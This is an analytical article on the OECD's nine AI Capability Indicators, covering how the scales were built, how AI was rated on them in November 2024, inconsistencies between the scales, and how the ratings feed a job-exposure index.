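# The OECD AI Capability Indicators: how AI systems are compared with human abilities

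## What the indicators are and how the scales were built

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that compare what artificial intelligence (AI) and robots can do with what people can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released them on 3 June 2025 as a beta version open to correction. Three of the nine domains concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The other six are language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; and metacognition and critical thinking. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one does not know an answer. Each scale has five levels, from things AI has done for years (level 1) to the whole of the corresponding human ability (level 5). The OECD's experts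 rated AI in each domain at the highest level that the best systems of November 2024 reached reliably.

The OECD wrote the indicators for policy makers and other non-specialists, and asked AI researchers to correct the indicators. They come from its AI and Future of Skills project, which Stuart Elliott leads at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. According to the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the team wants to know which human capabilities will stay too difficult for AI and robotics over the next few decades, and what education would let most people develop them. Because the indicators came out of a project on education and work, they cover physical tasks such as tidying a cluttered bench and social skills such as judging the mood of a room, as well as language and reasoning.

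The OECD uses "abilities" for the basic types of things that humans can do and "capabilities" for those that AI can do.

### Tests made for people

Elliott writes in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that the project originally planned to use tests designed for humans, rather than scales. In a 2016 pilot, computer scientists judged whether the AI of the day could answer each question from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which measures literacy and numeracy. The team pooled these judgements and compared them with adults' scores.

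When the team repeated the exercise about five years later, the experts expected AI to perform better in literacy than before, and they disagreed less. In numeracy, they disagreed more and expected slightly worse performance than before, which was implausible. This was partly because the question didn't make clear how general a system they should have in mind. Many of them said that AI could answer any particular type of numeracy question if somebody built a system for that type.

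The team then changed the wording. It showed the experts the whole test domain with examples, asked them to imagine a system trained for that domain with current techniques, and only then asked about the remaining questions. It tried this in 2022 on science questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. The pooled ratings closely matched the later score of GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. This is decent evidence that a group of experts can judge overall performance accurately, which matters because the finished scales rely heavily on such groups. But the experts disagreed a good deal on individual questions. Elliott also estimates that only several hundred people worldwide are qualified to do the ratings, and each would need hours for every test.

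Certification exams for jobs looked more promising because they contain real work. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports two pilots from 2022. In July, 12 experts rated their confidence, from 0% to 100%, that AI could do the whole of each of 13 tasks from six occupations. The tasks included moving a paralysed patient, machining a metal part and giving a manicure. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. Kalamova counts nine of the 13 tasks as settled, but the rule required only seven experts to lean the same way. One expert's average over all the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%.

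Some of that spread probably came from the materials. One task called for a 3D computer model of a part without saying what the part was. Experts also tended to trust AI more with tasks that had short descriptions (35% for the manicure, against 19% for a chemical hair treatment with full instructions). But Kalamova points out that a manicure may be easier and safer, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the short description misled anyone.

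In September the team tried again with nine of the tasks. This time the experts rated AI on the capabilities each task requires, using 18 categories from the consultancy McKinsey, each with three levels. They liked the approach but criticised the scales. The example for the lowest level of "natural language generation" was web crawl results, which involve search rather than language generation. Many of the top levels were described as "high human-like" without specifying which humans were meant. The experts asked for at least five levels, clear thresholds and concrete examples. Kalamova names O*NET as a better model because it illustrates its levels with specific tasks. O*NET is the US database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities required in about 900 occupations.

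### From tasks and test scores to capabilities

The occupational pilots had exposed a problem with comparing AI and humans by task, because a single task can require several abilities. A nurse who moves a patient uses language, touch, strength, planning and tact all at once, and AI may be good at one of these and very bad at another. The number of tasks is also a problem. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the method chapter of the OECD's beta report, credits labour economists with a real advance in splitting occupations into tasks, but notes that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of them. Nobody can follow AI's progress through a list that long, so the indicators use nine scales, which are few enough for a minister to read.

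Another option was to use the tests that AI researchers already had. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, which contains both Elliott's and Kalamova's chapters, also covers this approach. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, and there are potentially thousands of them. Benchmarks avoid a problem that AI experts repeatedly raised with human tests, which is that examiners design them to pick up differences between people, and these may not be the differences that matter between machines. But Elliott found that the available benchmarks were scattered, uneven in quality and not organised under any common system of categories. Researchers drop a benchmark once AI has mastered it. Most benchmarks have no human results for comparison, and those results that do exist often come from small samples.

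Benchmark scores are also hard for lay readers to interpret. *From PISA to AI*, a blog post by the OECD team, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. According to the team, no one really knows whether that score means firms can use the model across the economy. A high score on exam questions is little help in judging whether a machine could lay tiles on a roof or keep order in a classroom.

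Independent work supports part of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that any claim of "human-level" AI depends on the benchmark and on which humans took it. The OECD chose to describe levels in words, which are easier to read but harder to check. The paper instead keeps the benchmarks and recalibrates them so that each level reflects how rare success would be in the world population. Nearly everyone would succeed at level 0, and about one person in B⁵ at level 5, where the base B is set from human test results. Since no test has sampled the whole world, the method uses an LLM to extrapolate from the people who were tested.

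Another reason the OECD started from human abilities is that they hardly change. A scale that ends at full human performance should therefore stay usable as benchmarks are replaced.

### How the authors built a scale

The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Small teams wrote the individual scales, though their size varied. The OECD credits 14 authors for social interaction, three for language, and one, the cognitive scientist Christian Lebiere, for knowledge, learning and memory.

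Each team began by choosing the dimensions along which its domain gets harder for AI. The language team chose six: the meaning a system can handle, the forms of communication it covers (such as text and speech), the number of languages, its access to knowledge, its reasoning and its learning. The team then described five levels, with every dimension advancing from one level to the next. The OECD wanted the levels to differ in kind, so that a better score alone wouldn't move a system up. Four rows of the language scale follow in shortened form.

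| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | From one body of text | From several bodies of text | On the scale of the web | Real-time knowledge of the world |
| Languages | One | Those with the most data | A variety | Very many, some with little data | Any, picked up from small datasets |
| Learning | Only rules that people write | Retraining, perhaps with a new design | Fine-tuning of a trained model | Continuous, with no major redesign | Lifelong, with no separate training cycles |
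| Typical task | Keyword search | Parsing sentences | Scoring essays | Dialogue | Describing video |

The teams then gathered evidence linking AI systems to the levels, and the amount available varied widely between domains. Language has thousands of tests, so the language team sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task used to organise the field and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. The vision team took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked robustly, and placed each one on the vision scale. It also collected judgements on 32 component skills from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. The metacognition team estimated how much self-monitoring each question in three benchmarks required, and compared LLMs' performance with those estimates.

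Other domains had much less evidence than vision. Few benchmarks deal with the full complexity of social interaction, so the team working on that scale described well-known systems, such as ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO, along seven dimensions. Lebiere worked from the design of AI systems, asking what kinds of information they can store, retrieve and learn. For creativity, there were examples but no comprehensive benchmark. A level on the creativity scale is therefore based mostly on two specialists' interpretation of a few cases, while the same level on the vision scale is based on a count of working applications.

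Where benchmarks were missing, the scales relied on expert judgement. Elliott had argued in advance that this would be necessary, because nobody writes a benchmark for a task that is far too hard for AI, and researchers stop testing a task once AI has solved it. In between, as researchers make progress, benchmarks multiply, and experts are needed mainly to choose among them and interpret them. Experts therefore have to judge both ends of every scale, where Elliott expected them to agree fairly easily.

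That seems right for the bottom end. Agreement is less reassuring at the top, since experts can agree and still be wrong about how far off something is. There had already been a hint of this when ChatGPT appeared a few months after the 2022 job pilots and, as Kalamova acknowledges, narrowed some of the gaps in language and reasoning that the experts had just described.

In late 2024, 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales. Some assessed whether the overall framework covered enough, and others reviewed individual scales in their own field. The OECD revised the scales in response and acknowledged the problems that remained. Some scales compare AI with the average person and others with an expert, and some capabilities overlap. Hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present false information as fact, comes up in several places. The knowledge scale places overcoming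 it at level 5, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of one's own knowledge, which seems to be much the same ability, at level 3.

### What the levels mean

Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages in a web search. At the lower levels, AI is often faster and more accurate than any person. At level 5, a system reproduces every aspect of the human ability. For creativity, this means matching world-class creators and deciding for itself what to make. The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities.

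Between those ends, the order follows what is hard for AI. People would often rank the same tasks quite differently. Equations and scheduling problems, stated in precise technical terms, belong to level 1 of the problem-solving scale, though plenty of adults struggle with them. Catching a waiter's eye is at level 4 for social interaction. On the creativity scale, winning a video game with a strategy nobody expected is at level 3, one step below a funny and fitting wedding speech. A level 4 is thus no sign that a skill is rare or prestigious among humans, and anyone who reads the scales like school grades will misread them. (The metacognition scale is a partial exception. Its authors tried to describe the demands of a task without referring to either AI or humans.)

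The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the scales run from developments already achieved, at the bottom, to those still missing, at the top. Human ability fixes the end point, but the steps before it reflect what specialists in 2024 thought AI had done and had left to do. That is in tension with the promise that the scales would be stable, and AI won't necessarily reach the steps in that order. This ordering also helps explain why all nine ratings were level 2 or 3.

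The OECD is also not quite consistent about what a system must do to reach a level. According to the overview, it needs most of the aspects described at that level, but according to the method chapter, AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that point. This difference could decide the rating of a borderline system.

### Dates and the technical report

The experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, about seven months before the beta report came out. In that report, the OECD refers to a technical volume released alongside it, but the volume seems to have come out later. The project's OECD publication list has a 243-page item dated 14 November 2025, which is very likely the technical report. In its description of the volume, the OECD also refers to the June release as a past event and mentions early feedback from computer scientists and policy makers.

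The technical report, by 32 authors, explains in detail how all nine scales were built and presents a new method for using them to study the demand for skills. It also contains a tenth scale, a draft indicator of consciousness. The OECD left this scale out of the beta release, and its description of the volume gives no reason. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary on an EU skills platform, refers to ten indicators, but the OECD still calls the tenth a draft. Work on the consciousness scale was probably under way before June 2025, since the OECD's acknowledgements in the beta report thank Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, among the developers, and Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who also writes about consciousness, among the reviewers and advisers.

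## How AI was rated on the nine scales

The experts rated AI at level 3 on four of the nine scales and at level 2 on the other five. The table gives each rating, a shortened version of the OECD's description of that level, and the weaknesses that, in the experts' view, kept AI from reaching the next level. The ratings and weaknesses describe AI as of November 2024.

| Scale | Rating | What AI at this level can do | What kept AI off the next level |
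|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Understand and produce correct meaning in text, speech and images, in a variety of languages | Weak analytical reasoning; hallucination |
| Creativity | 3 | Produce valuable, novel and surprising work that departs from its training data | No intentions of its own, no self-assessment, little ability to adapt to a changing setting |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learn meanings from massive datasets and generalise to new situations | No step-by-step learning from contact with the world; no awareness of gaps in its knowledge |
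| Vision | 3 | Cope with some variation in lighting and in how objects look; do several subtasks | Large variations; no improvement from its own feedback |
| Social interaction | 2 | Pick up basic signals and emotions, recall events and adapt slightly | In LLMs, no body or identity and limited perception; in social robots, very basic problem solving |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solve complex professional problems stated in a field's usual technical terms | Too brittle with problems stated in everyday language |
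| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitor its own understanding and make informed guesses from incomplete information | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with evaluating its own knowledge |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle varied shapes and some pliable materials in controlled places, with no time limit | Clutter, changing surroundings, and objects that vary in shape, size and weight |
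| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carry out short, well-defined tasks in mostly static places | Unreliable at multi-step tasks and at working with people |

The example tasks in the OECD's full scales help show how far apart the levels are. On the manipulation scale, picking toy blocks off a table and putting them in a container is at level 2, setting the table for a meal is at level 3, and unloading a dishwasher is at level 4. On the robotic intelligence scale, fruit-picking robots are at level 2, and a hospital robot that both carries things and cleans would be at level 3.

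### The best system sets the rating

According to the OECD's method chapter, each rating refers to the state of the art in a domain rather than to one product. The nine ratings are based on quite different systems. LLMs such as GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, determined the ratings for language and for knowledge, learning and memory.

On the problem-solving scale, the rating is based on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data. The OECD's examples include planning programs and model checkers, which test whether a design can ever break its specification. These programs beat any human at narrow jobs such as planning logistics. LLMs can accept a problem stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 capability, but the experts judged them brittle and "more at level 1" in the kinds of problems they can handle. They thought the preview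 of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, was still too brittle. The OECD left later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to its next edition.

For creativity, the OECD's example of a level 3 system is AlphaZero, a Google program from 2017 that learned chess and shogi by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with explicit search, and it found efficient strategies that surprised people. The OECD calls LLMs typical level 2 systems because, it argues, they learn from text humans have already written and so can't produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge. It bases this argument on how LLMs work rather than on test results. The OECD's creativity chapter is also inconsistent on this point. It describes surprise as "apparent" in recent foundation models (large general-purpose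 models, which include LLMs), but a few lines later it says LLMs struggle to produce surprising outputs.

AlphaZero is also an odd program to represent level 3. It does something close to one of the level's tasks, winning a video game with an unexpected strategy, but it cannot do others, such as arguing a point successfully in a political debate or composing an art installation that tells a story.

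No single system earned all nine ratings. Judging by the OECD's comments, an LLM of late 2024 was at level 3 for language and knowledge, level 2 for social interaction, creativity and metacognition, and near level 1 for problem solving. Treating the table as a description of ChatGPT would therefore overrate it on two scales.

### Evidence for vision, metacognition and social interaction

The vision rating has the firmest support. The team placed half of its 120 applications at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The 32 component skills, such as locating an object or analysing motion, were spread similarly, with a third at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, and a few at level 4 or below level 1. The OECD concludes that level 3 is the highest level at which AI performs robustly. The agreement between the two sets of results is reassuring, though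 they aren't fully independent. The judgements on component skills came partly from the team's own reading and partly from ChatGPT.

The three applications at level 4 are harder to reconcile with the lower rating. The team had chosen applications that performed fairly robustly, and if the best system sets the rating, one reliable application at level 4 ought to be enough. The OECD says these systems had only limited level 4 capabilities and weren't reliable enough. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about a handful of cases. The experts were more generous with creativity, where the level 3 rating depends heavily on one game-playing program.

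The metacognition rating is less quantitative than it looks. The team's estimates of how much self-monitoring each benchmark question requires appear to come from a bachelor's thesis that one of the scale's two authors wrote and the other supervised. The thesis, Jiang Chen's *Metacognition and critical thinking* (2024), covers the same three benchmarks and the same three dimensions, using 180 questions in all. Forty-six test whether a model recognises that it has no way to answer a question, such as what Barack Obama ate for breakfast yesterday. Another 68 ask which facts are sufficient to answer a question, and 66 ask whether a short passage supports a claim.

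GPT-4 assigned the levels and was also one of the two main models tested. To check its labels, seven people scored 20 of the questions on three separate aspects of metacognition. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.40 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and GPT-4's scores correlated with the human average at 0.46. Agreement among the raters was lowest (0.27) on how hard it is to tell whether one knows the answer, which is a core part of metacognition. Jiang Chen concludes that GPT-4 could serve as a reliable annotator, which seems generous. The check also didn't cover the merged five-level scale used for the main results.

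There is also some doubt about whether the levels measure metacognition or just difficulty. Jiang Chen trained programs to predict from a question's level whether a model would answer it correctly, and scored them on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Programs using the metacognition levels scored 0.716 for GPT-3.5 and 0.688 for GPT-4. Programs using a plain difficulty rating did about as well, scoring 0.679 for GPT-3.5 and either 0.688 or 0.707 for GPT-4, depending on the table in the thesis. Within two of the three benchmarks, predictions from the metacognition levels were little better than guessing, which Jiang Chen attributes to the small number of questions.

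None of the 180 questions reached level 5, so the thesis estimates performance there by extending a straight line from the lower levels. Jiang Chen calls the findings "indicative rather than definitive", and 180 questions are too few to decide between neighbouring levels. The OECD's overview chapter puts the most advanced LLMs at level 2, but its chapter on the scales puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3".

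Social interaction had so few benchmarks that there were hardly any results to count. The OECD notes that rating is also difficult because people tend to believe an AI system is responding to them socially even when it isn't. The team described its example systems along seven dimensions. Three concern the setting (whether the system has a body, remembers earlier encounters and has a distinct identity), and four are skills (communication, dealing with emotion, perceiving other people and solving social problems).

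GPT-4o and Sony's AIBO were both rated level 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited perception. AIBO had a body, basic perception and an identity, but was much worse at solving social problems. The OECD counts having a body because full human social life takes place between people who have bodies and meet over time. That makes sense for a care home or a classroom, but much less for a telephone helpline or an exchange of emails, where the rating probably understates what an LLM could do.

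The physical scales had some tests, but mostly easy ones. For manipulation, the OECD's author found 11 benchmark tasks, which cover the lower levels, but no benchmark that covers level 4 or 5 comprehensively. Few manipulation benchmarks have public rankings that would show progress over time. The robotic intelligence team reached a consensus by combining published research with workshops and interviews. The problem-solving team had more to draw on, with five to ten AI benchmarks, human tests that could be adapted, and example systems for each level, but its rating still depended on which kind of system it chose to examine.

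### Applying the rule

The two wordings of the OECD's rule, "most aspects" of a level and "all aspects", can be reconciled if any single system needs most of the aspects and AI as a whole must cover all of them. The method chapter gives this reading some support, since it says that a specific system may lack some aspects of a level. The reading fits social interaction quite well, where GPT-4o and AIBO each cover aspects that the other lacks.

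For language, the experts placed LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because of weak analytical reasoning, hallucination and the inability to learn as they go. The OECD settled on level 3 because LLMs had most of the other aspects of that level. No other kind of language system made up for the LLMs' faults, so language would have been rated level 2 if AI had to show every aspect of a level. It is a little strange that the faults include the inability to learn on the go, since level 3 requires only occasional fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. The typical task at level 4 is dialogue, which ChatGPT is designed for.

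The problem-solving rating raises a different doubt. The OECD's description of level 1 includes planning, scheduling and work with logical constraints. Level 2 requires a system to combine numbers with qualitative reasoning, for example about space or time, and to foresee how a situation might develop. Yet the OECD's examples for level 2 are planners, model checkers and satisfiability solvers, which search for solutions that meet logical constraints. Specialists may see more in these programs than the short descriptions convey, but as the levels are worded, the programs seem to fit level 1 at least as well.

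Some faults lower a system's rating on one scale but not on another. Hallucination is among the reasons LLMs fell short of level 3 for problem solving, but an LLM can hallucinate and still be at level 3 or even level 4 on the knowledge scale. Critical thinking is at level 5 on the language scale, while its counterpart on the metacognition scale is at level 3. The OECD explains that its experts disagreed about how hard hallucination will be to fix, and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. It adds that hallucination is only one of several problems AI has to overcome. That is fair, but the scales still differ on how close hallucination is to being fixed.

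The ratings also conflict on self-knowledge. At level 2 of the metacognition scale, which the experts thought AI had reached, a system can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. But awareness of gaps in one's knowledge is also a level 4 capability on the knowledge scale, and the OECD writes that no AI agent had shown it. Noticing a gap when a question exposes it may differ from looking for gaps to fill, but the short descriptions don't make that distinction clear. The OECD also credits GPT-4o with strong social memory skills, then lists limited social memory among AI's remaining problems a few lines later.

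The example tasks can mislead too, most of all for metacognition. At level 1 of that scale, a robot has to tell the user how long it will take to cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests, which includes working out whether it can replace the cream and do all the cooking. At level 5, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to somebody called Jason. Emailing the file would be much easier than making the soup for most people and most machines. The levels concern only how much a system must monitor its own thinking, so a rating of 2 doesn't mean that AI could carry out the tasks at levels 1 and 2. According to the OECD's own manipulation rating, robots in November 2024 struggled with slippery objects and precise movements, so they could not have made the soup.

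### Which humans the scales refer to

The top of every scale is meant to represent human ability, but the human standard differs between scales. For vision, level 5 is ordinary human sight. For manipulation, it is the precision and efficiency of a skilled human under strict time limits. For creativity, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators. An ordinary person would therefore be at level 5 for vision but level 4 for creativity.

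Some of the top levels describe abilities that no human has. A level 5 system for social interaction has unlimited social memory and fits into any social environment, and a level 5 language system can learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data. Yet the OECD says that it has left AI capabilities beyond the human range for possible later extensions of the scales. Even the metacognition scale, which was meant to describe tasks without reference to humans or AI, was applied using a human comparison. In the longer version of the scoring instructions, Jiang Chen told GPT-4 to judge how difficult each question would be for "an average respondent".

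Comparing ratings across scales is therefore risky. AI at level 3 is two steps below an ordinary person in vision but only one step below in creativity, and the steps may not be the same size, so averaging the nine ratings would make little sense. The same problem weakens the OECD's summary that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales", because how far behind depends on whether AI is compared with a typical adult, a specialist or an ideal that nobody meets. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* avoids this by using one reference group, the world population, for every scale. The OECD lists clearer human baselines among its next steps.

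### Why every rating is 2 or 3

The OECD calls the clustering of ratings at levels 2 and 3 "an indirect consequence" of how it built the first scales. Level 1 covers problems solved long ago, and levels 4 and 5 mostly describe things that AI couldn't yet do reliably in 2024. The state of the art in almost any domain therefore fell at level 2 or 3, whether AI was progressing quickly or slowly there.

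The narrow range therefore doesn't show that AI was about equally good at language and at handling objects. The ratings differ almost entirely in whether AI got a 2 or a 3, and several of the hardest judgements were between those two levels. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its view of the state of the art in 2024 and with how it spread capabilities over the five levels. LLMs only just reached level 3 for language, and one OECD chapter places them between 2 and 3 for metacognition, so a slightly different reading of the same evidence could have reversed those two ratings.

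## From capability levels to jobs and schooling

The OECD mainly uses the scales to compare AI's abilities with those that jobs require. Someone decides which level an occupation requires on each of the nine scales, then subtracts AI's level. The difference is called the capability gap. If a job requires level 4 for vision and AI is at level 3, the gap is 1.

The OECD hadn't yet done this systematically when it released the beta version. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, a chapter of the beta report, describes its plan. People who know the jobs would first judge the capability levels required for a representative sample of occupations and tasks. The OECD would then use AI-based techniques and statistical inference to extend their judgements to all the occupations in O*NET, and to the tens of thousands of tasks in O*NET and its European counterpart, ESCO. The OECD expects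 full automation to be possible where AI has every capability a job requires, but if AI has only some of them, it expects people to work with AI and supply the rest.

The extension by AI is the weakest part of this plan, because a model, rather than people who know the work, would set the required levels for most occupations. In Jiang Chen's thesis, GPT-4's scores for test questions agreed only loosely with people's. Newer models would probably do better, and jobs may be easier to judge than test questions. But a one-level error in a job's requirements changes the gap as much as a one-level error in AI's rating.

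After calculating the gaps, the OECD wants to discuss the affected tasks with people in the occupation. The discussions would cover whether society would ever want AI to do each task, whether a system that can do it exists or is on the way, and what people would have to change to work alongside it. The results would be short scenarios, which the OECD calls vignettes.

One published vignette imagines AI at level 3, the midpoint of the problem-solving scale and one level above its actual rating, during an outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease. AI systems spot the outbreak, run experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and discover how the virus works, and thousands of vaccine doses follow within days. People direct the effort, test hypotheses in mice and handle the ethical issues. The OECD adapted the story from a 2019 research roadmap. It may start a useful discussion, but it isn't deduced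 from the scale, and it is hard to see how the wording of level 3 implies these abilities.

### The AI Exposure Measure

According to Bortolaso's summary, the OECD technical report of November 2025 introduces an "AI Catch-Up Index", which links the scales to occupational data to find the human abilities that AI is most likely to automate or transform. The index was probably a forerunner of the measure that the OECD published six months later.

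*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), a working paper dated 26 May, compares AI with the requirements of occupations on all nine scales and combines the gaps into an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means AI is close to what the job requires, which the OECD calls high exposure. The OECD wants the measure to help policy makers think about the next 5 to 10 years. The published ratings date from November 2024, so if the index uses them, its ratings of "current" AI were 18 months old when the paper came out.

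The table gives the values for seven groups of occupations, as reported in InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026).

| Group of occupations | AI Capability Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

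The gap between AI's capabilities and the demands of the job is at or near zero for billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers. Chief executives, judges, psychiatrists and firefighters are among the occupations with the largest gaps.

The values look like sums of the gaps on the nine scales. With AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, the average gap could be at most about 2.6, even for a job that required level 5 on all nine, but the sum could reach 23. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a news report on the paper, also refers to a "total gap index". Scales on which AI exceeds a job's requirements probably don't reduce the total, since otherwise undemanding jobs would fall below zero.

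If the index is a plain sum, even the 6.4 for community and social service averages only about 0.7 of a level per scale. The occupations that the OECD describes as furthest from AI would then be less than one level away from it on average, which is much closer than phrases such as "most protected" suggest.

The low value for food preparation and serving is also hard to reconcile with the scales' example tasks. Unloading a dishwasher is at level 4 for manipulation, where AI was at 2. A robot that both carries things and cleans would be at level 3 for robotic intelligence, where AI was also at 2. A restaurant job that involves unloading the dishwasher, carrying plates and wiping tables would therefore have a total gap of at least 3, even without counting the skills needed to talk to customers, but the average for the group is 2.5. The index may rely on newer ratings, or it may describe the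 typical demands of a job and leave out its hardest tasks. In the second case, an occupation can have a small gap even though AI can't do some of its everyday work.

InvestmentNews also reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to programmers, mathematicians, people in business and finance, and some managers and life scientists. The way the index seems to work helps explain this. Five of the nine scales are cognitive (all except social interaction and the three physical ones), so a one-level advance on each could take up to five points off an occupation's total.

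The index is therefore also very sensitive to the ratings. A difference of one level on one scale can take a whole point off the total for an accountant or a programmer, so ratings that were close calls, such as those for language and metacognition, affect which professions look exposed.

### A teacher's task

The OECD's 2025 chapter analyses the O*NET task of adapting teaching methods and materials to students' different needs and interests. It puts the task at level 5 for language because teachers have to tailor explanations and feedback to students with different skills and cultural backgrounds. It puts the task at level 4 for problem solving because they have to work out what is stopping a student or a group from understanding, and at level 5 for social interaction because they have to build rapport and respond to emotional cues. The OECD calls these judgements tentative.

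The table below subtracts the November 2024 ratings and then shows what would happen if some of them rose. It is only an illustration and covers three of the nine scales.

| | Language | Problem solving | Social interaction | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level required | 5 | 4 | 5 | |
| AI's rating | 3 | 2 | 2 | |
| Gap | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Gap if language rises to 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Gap if all three rise by one level | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
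| Gap if social interaction alone rises to 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The last two rows have the same total but would mean quite different things for a school. If all three ratings rose by one level, AI would still fall short on everything the task requires. If only social interaction rose, to level 5, AI could build rapport with a class as well as any teacher but would still be poor at working out why a student is stuck.

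The gaps on these three scales total 7, already more than the 5.8 reported for educational instruction on all nine. Part of the difference may come from comparing one demanding task with whole occupations, some of which involve less teaching. But the OECD probably also overestimated in 2025 what the task requires. Level 5 on both the language and social interaction scales includes abilities that no human has, yet teachers adapt their lessons without them. If the task needed only level 4 on both, the gaps would be 1, 2 and 2, and their total of 5 would be below 5.8.

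### What the subtraction assumes

The levels are ranks, so they show the order of the steps on a scale but not the distance between them. Subtracting one level from another treats all the steps on a scale as equal, and adding those differences across scales treats a step in vision as equal to a step in creativity.

This can change which job looks more exposed. Suppose one job requires level 5 for vision, where AI is at 3, and nothing else that AI lacks. Its total gap is 2. Another job requires level 3 for each of manipulation, robotic intelligence and social interaction, where AI is at 2, so its total gap is 3. The first job looks more exposed. But nobody has measured how hard the last step in vision is. If it is as hard as three ordinary steps, the first job's gap should be 4, and the order reverses.

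Ranks are enough, though, to tell whether a job requires a higher level than AI has reached on a given scale. A list of the scales on which AI falls short is therefore sounder and more useful than the total. A shortfall on one scale can be enough to keep a person in the job, however well AI does on the other eight. The list also shows what kind of AI would matter for the job, which the total can't. *The OECD AI exposure measure* finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

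*Competencias basicas de los adultos e IA* (2026), a study from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, uses the index and finds that exposure is concentrated in occupations with lower cognitive demands. Part of that pattern results from adding up the gaps. The index has five cognitive scales and three physical ones, so a job that requires a lot of thinking has more chances to build up a large total gap than one that requires very skilled hands.

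No single AI system earned all nine ratings, so a job can have a gap of zero even if no existing machine can do it. For a bookkeeping clerk, a gap of zero means that the best systems in the nine domains are together on a par with the clerk, but somebody would still have to combine them and make the result work in an office.

Even when AI can do the work, the job may not disappear. The OECD stresses that the outcome depends on adoption, regulation, how firms reorganise and what society chooses, so InvestmentNews goes too far when it writes that clerical workers face displacement "now". In the same article, Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at LPL Financial, argues that cheaper services can attract enough new customers to increase employment. He says diagnostic imaging centres, which many people expected to cut staff because of AI, were hiring in April 2026, while demand for bookkeeping had fallen.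 One month of payroll data is weak evidence, but it illustrates how demand can rise for one kind of work exposed to AI and fall for another.

The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, finds no widespread job displacement from AI so far, though the risk appears higher for early-career and low-skilled workers.

### Other measures of exposure

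Most other measures start from tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) follows Eloundou and colleagues in counting a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It separates tasks that a general-purpose AI system can speed up directly from those that need extra software or the ability to interpret images. Combining the two groups into one score for an occupation requires choosing a weight for the second, and the paper acknowledges that this weight "is not an empirical quantity". Task-based measures therefore also involve an arbitrary choice, though readers can at least vary the weight and see how the scores change.

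The two approaches also measure different things. A lawyer might draft contracts in half the time with AI but still have to argue in court and take responsibility for the advice. Many of the lawyer's tasks would then count as exposed, while the capability gap for the occupation would stay large. Both results would be correct. A minister would use task exposure to judge whether AI will change legal work, and the capability gap to judge whether it could replace lawyers.

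According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, older measures of computerisation and automation identified lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs as exposed, while recent ones based on AI capabilities give higher scores to cognitive, analytical, administrative and managerial work. Clerical work is highly exposed on both kinds of measure, and the results differ mostly for professionals and managers. The OECD's index is also based on AI capabilities, but its low-gap groups include production and food service, and chief executives are near the high-gap end. In this respect its results resemble the older measures more than the recent ones.

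Another OECD report, which uses a 2021 measure of AI exposure by Felten, Raj and Seamans, has contrasting figures. The most sought-after skills in its highly exposed occupations include management and business processes. The OECD describes this kind of exposure as the likelihood that AI tools will augment or transform a job, so "highly exposed" means something different in the two publications.

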